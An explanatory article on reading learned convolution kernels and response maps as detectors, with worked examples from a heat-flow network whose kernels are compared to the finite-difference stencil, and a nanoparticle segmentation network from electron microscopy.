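# Reading learned convolution kernels and block outputs as detectors in image-to-image networks

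## Kernels, response maps and what it takes to call one a detector

An image-to-image network is a neural network that takes in an image, or a physical quantity laid out on a grid, and returns another grid of the same kind. A denoiser turns a grainy photograph into a clean one, and a segmentation network turns a microscope picture into a mask of the cells in it. Some networks take the temperature or velocity of a fluid at every grid point and return the values a moment later. Many networks compute their output directly, while others compute only a correction, which is then added to the input. *Residual Learning, Receptive Field, and UNet*, a set of course notes from 2025–26, favours the correction because blur and noise affect otherwise unrelated pictures in similar ways.

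Training sets the weights in these networks, so nobody knows in advance what any particular weight is for. To find out, researchers often display the kernels, the small arrays of weights that a layer slides over its input, and the response maps, the arrays of values that a layer outputs for a given image. They then attach names such as "vertical edge detector". The names are often plausible, and checking them takes some mostly simple arithmetic.

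### Convolution by hand

A greyscale image is a two-dimensional array of brightness values. A colour image is three such arrays, or channels. A convolution layer lays a kernel over one spot of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds the products and writes the sum to the same spot in its output. Then it moves one pixel along and repeats, with the same weights everywhere. In one dimension, for a signal x and a kernel w with three weights, the output y at position n is

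y[n] = w[−1]·x[n−1] + w[0]·x[n] + w[1]·x[n+1]

For the kernel [−1, 0, 1] this reduces to y[n] = x[n+1] − x[n−1], the right neighbour minus the left. The table omits the two end positions, where the kernel extends past the edge of the signal and the result depends on how the layer pads it.

| Signal | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Step | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
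| Ramp | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

This kernel measures a difference across two pixels, and three pixels are too few to determine whether that difference belongs to an edge. The first two rows alone would suggest an edge detector, but the kernel's response to the ramp, which has no edge, is twice as large as its response to the step. A gentler ramp, rising half a unit per pixel, gives exactly 1 at every position, the same value as the step.

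The formula above is strictly correlation, because mathematical convolution mirrors the kernel first. *Linear Image Filtering*, a chapter of an online MIT vision textbook, notes that most of the neural-network literature calls correlation "convolution", and that the distinction seldom matters when the kernels are learned. It does matter when reading the sign of a response from a picture, because mirroring [−1, 0, 1] makes the response to every rise negative. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook he produced with AI assistance, defines the mirrored operation and applies it to this kernel, but captions the result "positive while rising", which is true only without the mirroring.

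On real images the sum runs over two directions and over all input channels. For output channel o,

yₒ[n, m] = bₒ + Σ_c Σ_k Σ_l wₒ,c[k, l] · x_c[n+k, m+l]

where b is a constant called the bias and wₒ,c is the kernel slice, the two-dimensional part of the kernel that connects input channel c to output channel o. The layer adds the contributions of all its slices, so one slice on its own rarely accounts for a response. Usually a normalisation layer, a nonlinearity such as ReLU, or both then change the values further.

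### The filters that people compare kernels with

Most names for learned kernels come from the hand-designed filters that image processing used long before networks learned their own. Two quick checks, the sum of the weights and their symmetry, sort these filters. The sum is the response to a flat image of brightness 1, so a kernel that sums to one preserves average brightness and a kernel that sums to zero removes it. A zero-sum kernel that is its own mirror image gives zero on a ramp, because the ramp's rise on one side cancels its fall on the other. For example, [1, −2, 1] gives 0 throughout the ramp in the table and 0, 1, −1, 0 on the step, so it distinguishes the two signals, which [−1, 0, 1] does not.

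The frequency response is a fuller description. If the input is a sine wave that repeats every p pixels, the output is a wave with the same period, but its amplitude is multiplied by some factor. For [−1, 0, 1] the factor is 2·|sin(2π/p)|. It is close to zero for very slow waves and exactly zero for the fastest possible wave, 1, −1, 1, −1, where the left and right neighbours are always equal, as *Image Derivatives*, another chapter of the MIT textbook, points out. The factor is largest at a period of four pixels, where the wave 0, 1, 0, −1 comes out with twice its amplitude. For a given contrast, the supposed edge kernel therefore responds most strongly to fine stripes. Because any image is a sum of waves, and convolution treats each wave separately, the factors and position shifts for all waves describe a kernel completely.

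| Filter | Typical form | Sum of weights | Symmetry | Frequency response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | Rows 1 2 1, 2 4 2, 1 2 1, all divided by 16 | 1 | Unchanged by mirroring or quarter turns | Low-pass: keeps slow variation, weakens fast |
| Sobel | Rows −1 0 1, −2 0 2, −1 0 1 | 0 | Left and right opposite in sign, top and bottom alike | Band-pass across the edge, low-pass along it |
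| Laplacian | Rows 0 1 0, 1 −4 1, 0 1 0 | 0 | Unchanged by mirroring or quarter turns | High-pass: strongest on a one-pixel checkerboard |
| Laplacian of Gaussian | A central spot inside a ring of opposite sign | 0 | Round | Band-pass in every direction, peaking at a period of about 4.4 times the width σ of the Gaussian |
| Gabor | Stripes that fade out under a Gaussian window | 0 for sine stripes, often slightly off 0 for cosine stripes | Sine: opposite under a half turn. Cosine: unchanged | Band-pass for one period and one direction |

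The Sobel kernel averages along the edge to suppress noise. Birchfield adjusted several kernels to respond equally to an ideal step, then ran them over pure noise on a flat background. Both the bare [−1, 0, 1] kernel and Sobel responded even though there was no edge, with standard deviations of 20.93 and 12.97 grey levels respectively.

A Laplacian differences twice, which amplifies noise even more, so the Laplacian of Gaussian blurs first. Its response is positive on one side of an edge, negative on the other and zero at the edge itself, so the bright band in the response map lies beside the edge. Subtracting one Gaussian blur from a slightly wider one gives nearly the same response. On Birchfield's test image, the two responses had a correlation of 0.967.

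Hubel and Wiesel reported in 1959 that some cells in a cat's visual cortex fire for a bar or edge at one orientation and hardly at all for others, and later researchers found that Gabor functions model those cells well. Gabor filters are selective for orientation, but less so than the name "orientation detector" suggests. In Birchfield's test with four bars, the filter tuned to 0° gave a response of 2,580 to the bar at its preferred orientation, 612 to each diagonal bar and 343 to the perpendicular bar, which is 13% of the full response.

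Kernel size limits how much these comparisons can show. Many networks use three-by-three kernels, and at that size different filters can have the same or nearly the same weights. A sine Gabor with a round window whose standard deviation is about 0.85 pixels, sampled on a three-by-three grid, equals the Sobel kernel up to a constant factor. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of five pixels, cut down to three weights, becomes 0.331, 0.338, 0.331, which looks the same as a plain average. A learned kernel that "looks like Sobel" has nine weights in roughly the right pattern, and it may match several other filters as well.

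### Why the first layer is easier to read

Each weight in a first-layer kernel multiplies one pixel, so the kernel can be displayed as a small image. Among all patches with the same total squared contrast, a copy of the kernel produces the largest sum, so this image also shows the kernel's best-matching patch. However, a high-contrast patch that matches poorly can still produce a larger sum than a faint patch that matches perfectly.

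Fleuret's lecture handout *Looking at parameters* shows that kernels become hard to interpret by eye after the first layer. The 32 first-layer kernels of a LeNet, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, resemble edges at various angles. In AlexNet, a 2012 classifier of colour photographs, each first-layer kernel has three slices of 11 by 11 weights. Printed as red, green and blue, they make a small colour picture, such as a round green spot on red. But each second-layer kernel has 64 slices, and each slice multiplies the output of a first-layer channel after a nonlinearity. A bright weight in the slice for channel 17, for example, means that more output from that channel at that position raises the kernel's response, so interpreting the weight requires knowing what channel 17 responds to.

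In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) tried to supply that context for InceptionV1, a photograph classifier. They labelled each channel with a synthetic image that strongly activates it, and drew the weights between the labelled channels. They also multiplied the weights of successive layers, skipping the nonlinearities, to link early channels directly to late ones. This sometimes exposed a simpler structure and sometimes misled. For example, one channel responds to boundaries between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. It takes input from intermediate channels that fine texture excites on one side and inhibits on the other. These two influences cancel in the multiplied weights, so fine texture appears to have no effect on the channel, even though the channel depends on it heavily.

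### The U-Net and the reach of its later blocks

Later layers also draw on more of the image than the first layer does. The most important design here is the U-Net, which Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) introduced for biomedical images in *U-Net*. It has a contracting path, now usually called the encoder, and an expanding path, the decoder. Each encoder block applies two three-by-three convolutions with ReLU, then a pooling step halves the width and height by keeping the largest value in every two-by-two square. *Cost-Effective Active Learning for Melanoma Segmentation* (2017), which applies the network to skin lesions, counts 23 convolution layers. Ten are in the encoder and at the bottom, four enlarge the maps again, eight refine the enlarged maps, and one produces the output.

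Pooling discards information about precise position. Skip connections restore it by carrying the encoder's maps to the decoder block of the same size, which stacks them with the enlarged maps from the deeper layers. A decoder channel therefore receives both coarse context and fine detail. Sharp outlines in its response map may have come through the skip connection almost unchanged from an early layer, so they are weak evidence of what the later blocks compute.

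The receptive field is the part of the input that can influence one value in a response map. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived its width for a chain of layers:

r = 1 + Σ_l (k_l − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · s_(l−1)

Here k_l is the kernel width in layer l, and s is a layer's stride, the number of pixels the kernel moves at each step. Each layer widens the receptive field by its kernel width minus one, multiplied by the product of the strides of all earlier layers.

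Six three-by-three convolutions with no downsampling have a receptive field 1 + 6 × 2 = 13 pixels wide, because each convolution adds 2. Pooling with width 2 and stride 2 after the second and fourth convolutions makes the field wider. The first two convolutions still add 2 each, and the first pooling adds 1. One step on the shrunken map spans two pixels of the input, so the next two convolutions add 4 each and the second pooling adds 2. The last two convolutions add 8 each, which brings the total to 1 + 4 + 1 + 8 + 2 + 16 = 32 pixels. With the original U-Net's four poolings and ten convolutions, the field at the bottom is 140 pixels wide, compared with 21 without pooling.

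So a channel near the bottom of a U-Net can respond to the overall shape of a large object, unlike a channel in a first block. The formula gives only an upper limit. Pixels near the centre of the field have more routes to the output than pixels at its rim, so they count for more. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that influence follows a bell curve and that the part of the field that matters is only a fraction of the theoretical one. In some classifiers the limit is too large to be very informative. Araujo and colleagues computed 3,039 pixels for one 2016 network, far wider than the pictures it classifies. A channel with a field that size may still respond to nothing larger than a patch of texture, and only a test with patterns of different sizes can show what size of pattern it responds to.

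### Extracting and displaying a response map

Getting a response map only requires running the network on an image and saving a chosen layer's output. *Interpreting what ConvNets learn*, a chapter of an online deep-learning textbook, does this for a small cat-and-dog classifier. The classifier's first layer turns a photograph of a cat into 32 channels of 178 by 178 values each, and the chapter shows each channel as a panel in a grid. The same procedure works for an image-to-image network.

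The rescaling that follows affects the result most. To make all panels visible, the chapter's code subtracts each channel's own mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by 64, adds 128 and cuts off anything outside 0 to 255. The chapter draws the result on a colour scale that runs from dark purple through green to yellow. Each channel's average value lands in the middle of that scale, and values two or more standard deviations away land at the ends. A channel that ranges from 0 to 10 therefore produces the same panel as an exact copy divided by a thousand. A channel with almost no output except faint ripples from rounding or the image border shows as much contrast as the strongest channel in the layer. Only a channel that is zero everywhere stays blank. Since the middle of the scale stands for a different value in each panel, a reader cannot tell from the colour whether a spot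 is positive, zero or negative.

Printing the minimum and maximum beside each panel, or using one scale for the whole layer, fixes much of this. For values that can take either sign, a colour scale centred on zero makes the sign visible; Birchfield uses red and blue for the Laplacian. A common scale can still mislead, because a channel that looks faint may matter to the output if the next layer multiplies its small response by a large weight.

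### Three tests for a detector

A kernel or channel is a detector of a pattern if it responds to that pattern, it responds to little else, and the network's output depends on it for that pattern. People often use the word with evidence only for the first condition. For example, *Interpreting what ConvNets learn* plots one channel for one photograph and remarks that it "appears to encode a diagonal edge detector". The map does show high values along diagonal edges in that photograph, so this is a reasonable guess for a first look.

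A properly scaled response map can meet the first test for the images shown. It is weak evidence about other images, because it covers only one or a few and whoever picked them may have picked the ones that worked. Better evidence comes from artificial inputs that contain the pattern at known places and strengths, or from a large set of labelled images that nobody chose for the purpose.

It is harder to show that a kernel or channel responds to little else, because that requires a list of other patterns to test. For an edge detector, these include a ramp, fine stripes, noise, and a change in overall brightness. The kernel [−1, 0, 1] responds to all of these except the brightness change. In the first layer, one can work out much of this from the weights without running any images, provided one has the actual numbers and not only the shades, and takes into account the normalisation and nonlinearity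 that follow. This does not work for deeper channels. Synthetic images that maximise a channel's response are not enough either, because each shows one pattern that activates the channel and leaves out others that would activate it nearly as strongly. Selectivity is usually a matter of degree, as with the Gabor filter's 13%, so it helps to state the figure.

A picture of a kernel or a response map cannot meet the third test, because a channel may follow edges perfectly while the next layer gives it a weight near zero. The test requires an ablation, which means setting the channel to zero or to its average value, running the network again and comparing the outputs. If nothing changes, another channel may carry the same information and compensate for the loss. If the output gets worse, the ablation may have pushed later layers outside the range of values they received in training, which is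 one reason to try the average as well as zero. The location of the damage matters as much as its size. If removing a supposed edge channel degrades flat regions as badly as edges, the network does depend on the channel, but the ablation doesn't support calling it an edge detector.

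## A heat-flow network with three weights and a known right answer

Nobody knows the right weights for most learned kernels, but for diffusion along a line, numerical analysts worked out long ago which three weights carry it forward in time. Agyei-Baah, Rahman and Smith (2026), in *An Interpretable Convolutional Neural Network Framework for Fluid Dynamics*, trained a network with only three weights on this problem and compared the learned weights with the textbook ones. The two sets often agreed, but in some runs the network predicted its training data well with weights that were badly wrong. The network is small enough to work out why.

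The diffusion equation, ∂u/∂t = μ·∂²u/∂x², describes heat spreading along a rod. Agyei-Baah and colleagues use it to describe the speed u of a fluid between two flat walls, where μ is the viscosity and x is the distance from the bottom wall. The speed at each point changes at a rate proportional to the curvature of the speed profile, so peaks sink, dips fill in and a straight slope stays the same.

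### Why the kernel is a finite-difference stencil

The simplest numerical method estimates the curvature at a grid point by adding the two neighbouring values and subtracting twice the value in the middle. It then takes a small step forward in time:

uᵢ(t + Δt) = uᵢ(t) + C·[uᵢ₋₁(t) − 2uᵢ(t) + uᵢ₊₁(t)], with C = μΔt/Δx²

Such a set of weights is called a finite-difference stencil. In most of the experiments, 20 grid points cover a length of 4, so the spacing Δx is 0.2105. With μ = 0.02 and Δt = 0.1, C is 0.045125. Collecting the terms gives the kernel [C, 1 − 2C, C], or about [0.045, 0.910, 0.045]. Köhler (2026) points out in *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* that a convolution layer with three weights, no bias and no nonlinearity does exactly this calculation.

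Displayed as a picture, this kernel has a bright centre between two nearly black neighbours, and most people would call it a very faint blur. To see the curvature estimate, [1, −2, 1], one has to subtract [0, 1, 0], the kernel that leaves its input unchanged, and divide by C. All weights below are in this scaled form, which shows differences that a picture would hide. For example, one of the wrong answers, [0.14, −0.38, 0.15], is [0.006, 0.983, 0.007] before scaling, and its picture would look much like that of the right answer.

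To see what the weights must satisfy, call them b₋₁, b₀ and b₁ and expand the neighbouring values around the middle point, u(x ± Δx) = u ± Δx·u′ + ½Δx²·u″ ± …, where u′ is the slope and u″ the curvature. The kernel's output is then

(b₋₁ + b₀ + b₁)·u + (b₁ − b₋₁)·Δx·u′ + ½(b₋₁ + b₁)·Δx²·u″ + …

Only the curvature term should remain, with a coefficient of Δx². That requires three conditions:

- **Consistency:** b₋₁ + b₀ + b₁ = 0. Otherwise a uniform flow speeds up or slows down for no reason.
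- **Symmetry:** b₁ − b₋₁ = 0. Otherwise the profile drifts towards one wall.
- **Scaling:** b₋₁ + b₁ = 2. Otherwise the fluid has the wrong viscosity.

The only stencil that meets the conditions is [1, −2, 1], which gave 0 on the ramp in the previous section and gives 2 everywhere on the parabola 0, 1, 4, 9. With C above ½, even this stencil makes the fastest waves grow until the solution blows up, so the conditions do not guarantee stability.

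### What the network learned from each kind of data

Each run started from random weights and minimised the squared error in predicting the next time step. The training data came either from the stencil or from exact solutions of the equation, sampled on the same grid. The program set the speeds at the walls, so the network did not have to learn them.

| Training data | Learned weights |
|---|---|
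| Numerical solution, sine-wave start, one wall moving | [1.00003, −1.99997, 1.00003] |
| Exact solution of the same flow, which starts abruptly | [1.097, −2.199, 1.094] |
| Exact solution, smooth start that matches the wall speeds | [0.99, −1.98, 0.99] |
| Exact solution, both walls still (four runs) | [0.14, −0.38, 0.15], [0.09, −0.28, 0.10], [0.13, −0.36, 0.14], [−0.04, −0.03, −0.04] |
| Exact solution, fluid at rest, top wall suddenly moving | [0.39, −1.27, 0.77] |
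| The same with the bottom wall moving | [0.77, −1.27, 0.39] |
| Exact solutions of six different flows | [0.995, −1.986, 0.992] |
| Molecular-dynamics simulation | [0.984, −1.96, 0.976] |

When trained on numerical data, the network nearly always copied the rule that generated the data. A five-weight kernel trained on data from the three-point stencil came out as approximately [0, 1, −2, 1, 0].

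No three weights can reproduce the exact solutions, so a network trained on them learns compromise weights that depend on the flow. In the abrupt start, the top wall already moves at speed 1 while the fluid's initial sine wave is 0 at that wall. Agyei-Baah and colleagues blame this jump for weights that are 10% too large. The wave's short length is probably a bigger cause. The wave repeats in fewer than five grid points, too few for the stencil to measure its curvature well. It loses 7.6% of its height per time step under the exact equation but only 6.8% with [1, −2, 1], so matching the exact solution takes weights about 11% larger. In the run with the smooth start, the wave is more than three times as long and the mismatch is about 1%. The flows that start from rest have the jump without the wave, and their weights came out too small, which is also evidence against the jump as the cause.

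A kernel that differs from the textbook one may therefore work better on its own data. Over 200 steps, the kernel trained on exact data was at first more accurate than the one trained on numerical data, but later less accurate. In *Neural Emulator Superiority*, Koehler and Thuerey (2025) found that a simple kernel trained on an inaccurate solver's output could be more accurate than that solver on waves faster than the training wave.

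The lopsided kernels have a different cause. After the first time step, the exact speed one grid point away from the suddenly moving wall is about 0.0009 of the wall's speed, while the stencil gives 0.045, about fifty times too much. Training reduces this error by giving up accuracy elsewhere, and because the moving wall is always on the same side, the resulting weights need not be symmetrical. The network reached the same lopsided weights even when it started from [1, −2, 1]. Someone who didn't know the right answer could easily mistake this kernel for evidence of a real drift in the fluid. Swapping the walls rules that out, because the kernel flips with them.

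Training on both flows together gave [0.867, −1.719, 0.867], which looks more trustworthy, but the outer weights are still 13% too small. The learned weights also depended on the network's design. When the network had a second kernel for a convection term, which describes fluid carrying its own motion along, training on the top-wall flow gave [−0.47, −0.31, 0.51]. This looks more like a difference between neighbours than a curvature.

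The molecular-dynamics data came from a simulation of 619,885 molecules between two walls. The program applied Newton's laws to each molecule and contained no diffusion equation. Agyei-Baah and colleagues averaged the molecules' speeds in thin layers and trained the network on the averages. To scale the weights, they assumed a viscosity of 2.14, in the simulation's units, from earlier work. The outer weights are about 2% below 1, which corresponds to a viscosity of about 2.10, so the kernel measures viscosity fairly well. Some random starts gave unusable kernels, such as [1.085, −1.860, 1.077], until the training procedure was changed. These weights add up to 0.30, which would make even a uniform flow accelerate, so anyone could spot the problem by checking the sum, without knowing the right answer.

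### Why the runs with still walls disagree

The four runs with still walls used the same data but reached different kernels. Agyei-Baah and colleagues say this happened because still walls provide too weak a signal near the edges and because the random starting weights let training settle on different kernels that all fit the data. A calculation from their published weights gives a more specific reason.

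The fluid in these runs starts as a single sine wave, sin(kx) with k = π/2, which fits exactly once between the walls. Diffusion makes the wave lower but leaves its shape and position unchanged, so every frame of the training data is the same wave at a different height. Applying the three weights to it gives

[b₀ + (b₋₁ + b₁)·cos(kΔx)]·sin(kx) + (b₁ − b₋₁)·sin(kΔx)·cos(kx)

The cos(kx) term would shift the wave sideways. The wave in the data does not shift, so this term must be zero, and since sin(kΔx) is not zero, b₁ must equal b₋₁. Agyei-Baah and colleagues take the near-symmetry of the four kernels as a sign that the network captured a symmetry in the data. That is true in a narrow sense, but any three weights that keep one standing wave in place must be symmetrical, whatever they do to other flows.

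The rest of the expression sets how fast the wave shrinks. With cos(kΔx) = 0.946, the exact solution requires

b₀ + 0.946·(b₋₁ + b₁) = −0.109

The data therefore give two equations for three unknown weights, and infinitely many kernels satisfy both. One of them is [0, −0.109, 0], which gives the neighbours zero weight and multiplies every value by 0.995 at each step. It involves no diffusion, yet it predicts the training data perfectly.

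The next table compares the kernels on the training wave, a flat field, and the shortest wave the grid can represent, 1, −1, 1, −1. Multiplying each number by C gives the relative change in height per time step.

| Kernel | Training wave | Flat field | Fastest wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, −2, 1] | −0.108 | 0 | −4 |
| [0.14, −0.38, 0.15] | −0.106 | −0.09 | −0.67 |
| [0.09, −0.28, 0.10] | −0.100 | −0.09 | −0.47 |
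| [0.13, −0.36, 0.14] | −0.105 | −0.09 | −0.63 |
| [−0.04, −0.03, −0.04] | −0.106 | −0.11 | +0.05 |

The paper gives these weights to two decimals, which leaves an uncertainty of up to 0.015 in the training-wave column. Within that uncertainty, all the kernels agree with the required −0.109. A run in the paper's appendix allows a sharper check. It used the same flow and the network with the extra convection kernel. The convection kernel stayed close to zero, and the diffusion kernel was [0.8061033, −1.6343783, 0.806552]. On the training wave, the diffusion kernel gives −0.1091, which matches the exact solution to four decimals.

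The kernels behave very differently on other inputs. The first learned kernel in the table would remove more than half the speed of a uniform flow within 200 steps, although diffusion should leave such a flow unchanged. It also produces most of the training wave's decay by shrinking every value rather than by smoothing out the curvature. The last kernel would make the fastest wave grow slowly.

Agyei-Baah and colleagues also mapped the training error for many combinations of weights, assuming the outer two were equal. With still walls, the map has a long trench of equally good kernels, and each run stops at the point in the trench it reaches first. With one wall moving and a smooth start, the map has a single lowest point, and six runs all ended near [1, −2, 1]. That flow includes a straight slope between the walls, which the kernel must leave unchanged, so the kernel must be both consistent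 and symmetric. The decay of the flow's waves determines the kernel's scaling.

Training on solutions from the stencil itself would not help with still walls, because those solutions also contain only the one wave. Agyei-Baah and colleagues saw the same failure in that case.

He, Zhao and Zhong (2022) had already shown, in *How much can one learn a partial differential equation from its solution?*, that an equation of this general type, with constant coefficients, can be recovered from a single solution only if the solution contains enough waves of different frequencies. *IDENT Review* (2025) connects this result to the practical experience that identifying an equation is more reliable when the data vary more. The same counting of equations against unknown weights applies to Koehler and Thuerey's experiment, where a single wave was enough because it supplied two equations and their kernel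 had only two weights.

An earlier experiment shows that zero boundaries alone do not prevent a network from learning the correct kernel. In *Studying Shallow and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks as Learned Numerical Schemes*, Queiruga (2019) also trained three weights on exact solutions with zero boundaries, but used ten solutions with various starting profiles, most of them for training. All five runs came within about 0.3% of the correct kernel, [1, −2, 1]. Queiruga then replaced the squared error with a small second network, trained to tell predictions from real data. On the same solutions, this gave kernels such as [1.398, −1.149, 1.401] and [1.058, −3.196, 0.956]. The signs are correct, but the sizes are wrong and the sums are far from zero, so varied data are not enough if the training objective is poor.

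### Adding constraints

Agyei-Baah and colleagues fixed the runs with still walls by adding a penalty to the training error for breaking each of the three conditions. The weights then came out as [1.00, −2.00, 1.00]. Three conditions on three weights already determine the answer, so this result is little evidence of what the network can learn from data.

The scaling condition was enough by itself, which is more informative. The training wave already forces the outer weights to be equal, and if b₋₁ + b₁ = 2, the equation for the wave gives b₀ = −2.001. The calculation doesn't support Agyei-Baah and colleagues' conclusion that the network had mostly learned consistency from the data. For a symmetrical kernel that fits the wave, with outer weights between 0 and 1, the sum of the weights always lies between −0.11 and roughly 0, so a small sum doesn't show that the network learned consistency.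 Consistency follows only once the scaling is fixed, which requires knowing the viscosity in advance.

Long, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *PDE-Net*, had built constraints of this kind into a larger network, which was meant both to predict a two-dimensional flow and to reveal its equation. They describe a kernel q by its moments:

mᵢⱼ = (1 / i!j!) · Σ_k Σ_l kⁱ · lʲ · q[k, l]

Here k and l are the horizontal and vertical distances from the kernel's centre. As in the one-dimensional expansion, each moment is the coefficient of one derivative, apart from powers of the grid spacing. The sum of the weights, m₀₀, multiplies the value itself, while m₁₀ multiplies the horizontal slope and m₂₀ the horizontal curvature. In one dimension, consistency, symmetry and scaling are conditions on the first three moments. We can also use moments to quantify the resemblances from the previous section. The Sobel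 kernel has m₀₀ = 0, m₀₁ = 0 and m₁₀ = 8, so on a smooth image it measures eight times the horizontal slope per pixel.

A kernel has as many moments as weights, so fixing every moment would leave nothing to learn. PDE-Net fixes only enough moments to assign each kernel to one derivative, and learns the rest. Long and colleagues tested it on data simulated from an equation in which a substance both spreads and drifts, with noise added. The network's coefficients for the derivatives were close to the true ones, and those for derivatives missing from the equation were close to zero.

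A version of PDE-Net trained without the constraints predicted the flow better than the constrained network, but it was no longer possible to tell which kernel stood for which derivative, so the equation could not be read from it. Kernels of 7 by 7 weights gave reliable predictions for about ten times as long as kernels of 5 by 5, but did not seem to improve the coefficients. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a reading of the kernels is correct. A kernel in the constrained network looks like a horizontal derivative because the constraints require it to, so the finding is how much each derivative contributes, not the resemblance. *PDE-Net 2.0* (2018) kept the constraints and required each kernel to approximate its derivative to at least second order, so that halving the grid spacing cuts the error to about a quarter.

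### Why two dimensions are harder

Agyei-Baah and colleagues worked in one dimension because they expect kernels in two or three dimensions to be harder to read. The stencils would be larger, with more weights to determine, and the equations may contain mixed derivatives such as ∂²u/∂x∂y. Training would need more data, and probably extra constraints so that the kernel treats all directions alike or conserves quantities such as momentum.

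A three-by-three kernel has more than one right answer because it has nine weights, while the value, the two slopes and the three second derivatives set only six conditions on its moments. The Laplacian with rows 0 1 0, 1 −4 1, 0 1 0 meets all six for two-dimensional diffusion, and so does the kernel with rows 1 1 1, 1 −8 1, 1 1 1 after dividing every weight by 3. The two treat short waves differently but give nearly the same result on a smooth field, so two training runs could end with visibly different kernels that are both right.

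## Finding nanoparticle boundaries in electron microscope images

Textbooks give the right kernel for heat flow but not for finding metal particles in a noisy microscope image, so anyone interpreting a learned kernel has to rely on its resemblance to known filters and on whatever tests they can run. In *Understanding Important Features of Deep Learning Models*, a 2019 preprint that later appeared in *npj Computational Materials*, Horwath, Zakharov and colleagues reduced a segmentation network to a single kernel so they could inspect it. They described what the kernel detects in two ways, and their checks do not show which is right.

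### The images and the deep networks

Horwath and colleagues deposited a thin gold film on a silicon nitride chip, where it formed particles about 5 nanometres across. They heated the sample to 950 °C inside an electron microscope and recorded it at 400 frames per second. On a hot surface, particles merge, or some grow as others shrink, and the same changes degrade industrial catalysts. Measuring these changes requires the outline of every particle in every frame.

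The main dataset had 2,400 images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, 1,680 for training and 720 for testing. Particles covered only about 15% of the pixels. A fixed sequence of conventional image-processing steps produced the labels in 10 to 30 seconds per image, with no outlines drawn by hand. The researchers checked the labels by overlaying them on the images.

A U-Net did well on images shrunk to 512 by 512 pixels. Its final softmax turned each pixel's "particle" and "background" scores into probabilities that add up to one, and pixels with a particle probability above 0.7 counted as particle. On the 1024-pixel images, the same design gave blurred edges and needed a lower threshold of 0.4. Horwath and colleagues suspected that edges were harder to detect at higher resolution because the change from particle to background then spreads over several pixels.

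Of the changes tested across fifteen variants of the network, batch normalisation helped most. It also changes how a kernel's weights should be read. Enlarging the kernels from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 helped further, but adding layers did not seem to.

### One kernel, two descriptions

The reduced network has one convolution layer with one 9-by-9 kernel, followed by the softmax. With two classes and a single score z, the softmax amounts to

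p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where z is the convolution layer's output, so p exceeds 0.7 exactly when z exceeds 0.85. The network marks a pixel as particle when a weighted sum of the 81 pixels around it passes a fixed value. No later layer can change what the kernel does, which makes this a much easier case than the first layer of a U-Net.

The kernel has dark horizontal and vertical lines and a lighter, round patch. In one description, the lines detect edges, much like Gabor filters, and the patch is a blur. In the other, the lines are an artefact of the camera or of data augmentation, which enlarges the training set with shifted and cropped copies of its images. Without the lines, the kernel would resemble a Laplacian of Gaussian, which detects blobs.

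Horwath and colleagues mention that the lines lack a Gabor filter's stripes. Without stripes, a Gabor filter is only a soft line, which detects edges poorly. If the line runs through the centre of the kernel, the weights are the same on both sides, so a step edge along it produces the same sum as a flat area of medium brightness. A Sobel kernel has opposite signs on the two sides and responds most strongly to such an edge. Segmentation doesn't need a Sobel-like response, though, because the network has to determine which side of the edge a pixel is on.

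Adding up the 81 weights would help distinguish between the two descriptions. A Laplacian of Gaussian sums to zero, so it can only classify pixels within about four pixels of an edge. A kernel with a large blur component has a sum far from zero and measures local brightness. Horwath and colleagues discuss the kernel's shades and shapes but not this sum. A kernel nine pixels wide also has room for only a small Laplacian of Gaussian. With a σ of 1.5 pixels, its central spot is about four pixels across, which would suit only very small particles.

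### What their checks can decide

As a first check, they added a horizontal Gabor filter, a vertical one and a Gaussian, and got a pattern that looked like the learned kernel, so the first description is possible. But each filter has an adjustable width and strength, so sums of this kind can imitate many patterns, and the paper reports no attempt to build the kernel from a Laplacian of Gaussian plus stray lines. It would have been fairer to fit both combinations to the 81 weights and compare the remaining errors.

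*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) takes this more exact approach for a different family of networks. Earlier researchers had sorted millions of learned kernels into a few classes that resemble Gaussians and their derivatives, and the paper models those classes mathematically.

The second check was to train again with a 7-by-7 kernel, which came out similar. This rules out a pattern peculiar to a nine-pixel window, but the pattern could still come from the camera or the augmentation, because the smaller kernel was trained on the same kind of data and would pick up the same artefacts.

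The worry about the camera is reasonable. The edges of scattered particles run in every direction, so the particles give no obvious reason to favour rows and columns, but a camera might. If it adds the same random offset to every pixel in a row, the best kernel uses the other pixels in that row to estimate and cancel the offset, even where they contain no trace of the particle. If columns share offsets too, the kernel forms a cross. A weight in a trained kernel can therefore reflect the noise as much as the pattern. Augmentation could also favour rows and columns, because shifting an image by a fraction of a pixel mixes neighbouring values along them.

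Training on images rotated by 45 degrees would test the camera explanation, since a cross caused by the camera would rotate with them. Training on images from another camera would also test it. Horwath and colleagues took some of the paper's images with a second microscope and camera, but they do not report a kernel trained on those.

### The version with 32 kernels

A single kernel was useful mainly as an illustration. For practical segmentation, Horwath and colleagues used 32 kernels in the first layer, followed by a layer of 1-by-1 kernels that computes a weighted sum of the 32 response maps. They describe the 32 kernels as showing faint curved edges. The average of all 32 resembled the single kernel, slightly rotated.

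The rotation is weak evidence against the camera explanation, because a camera's rows have a fixed orientation. However, the network does not compute this average. Its second layer can add one kernel's response and subtract another's, while the plain average weights both equally. Setting the kernels to zero one at a time would have shown which ones the segmentation depends on, but the paper does not report this ablation.

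The scores are better evidence that a shallow network can find the particles. Precision is the share of pixels the network marks as particle that are also labelled as particle, recall is the share of labelled particle pixels that the network finds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Horwath and colleagues plot all three against the threshold and describe the shallow network as comparable to the deep ones. The comparison used 50 labelled validation images. The random split put near-identical consecutive frames into both training and test sets, and the researchers left out a separately recorded set because they only wanted to compare designs. The scores therefore give little evidence on whether a shallow network of this kind would generalise better, as they expected.

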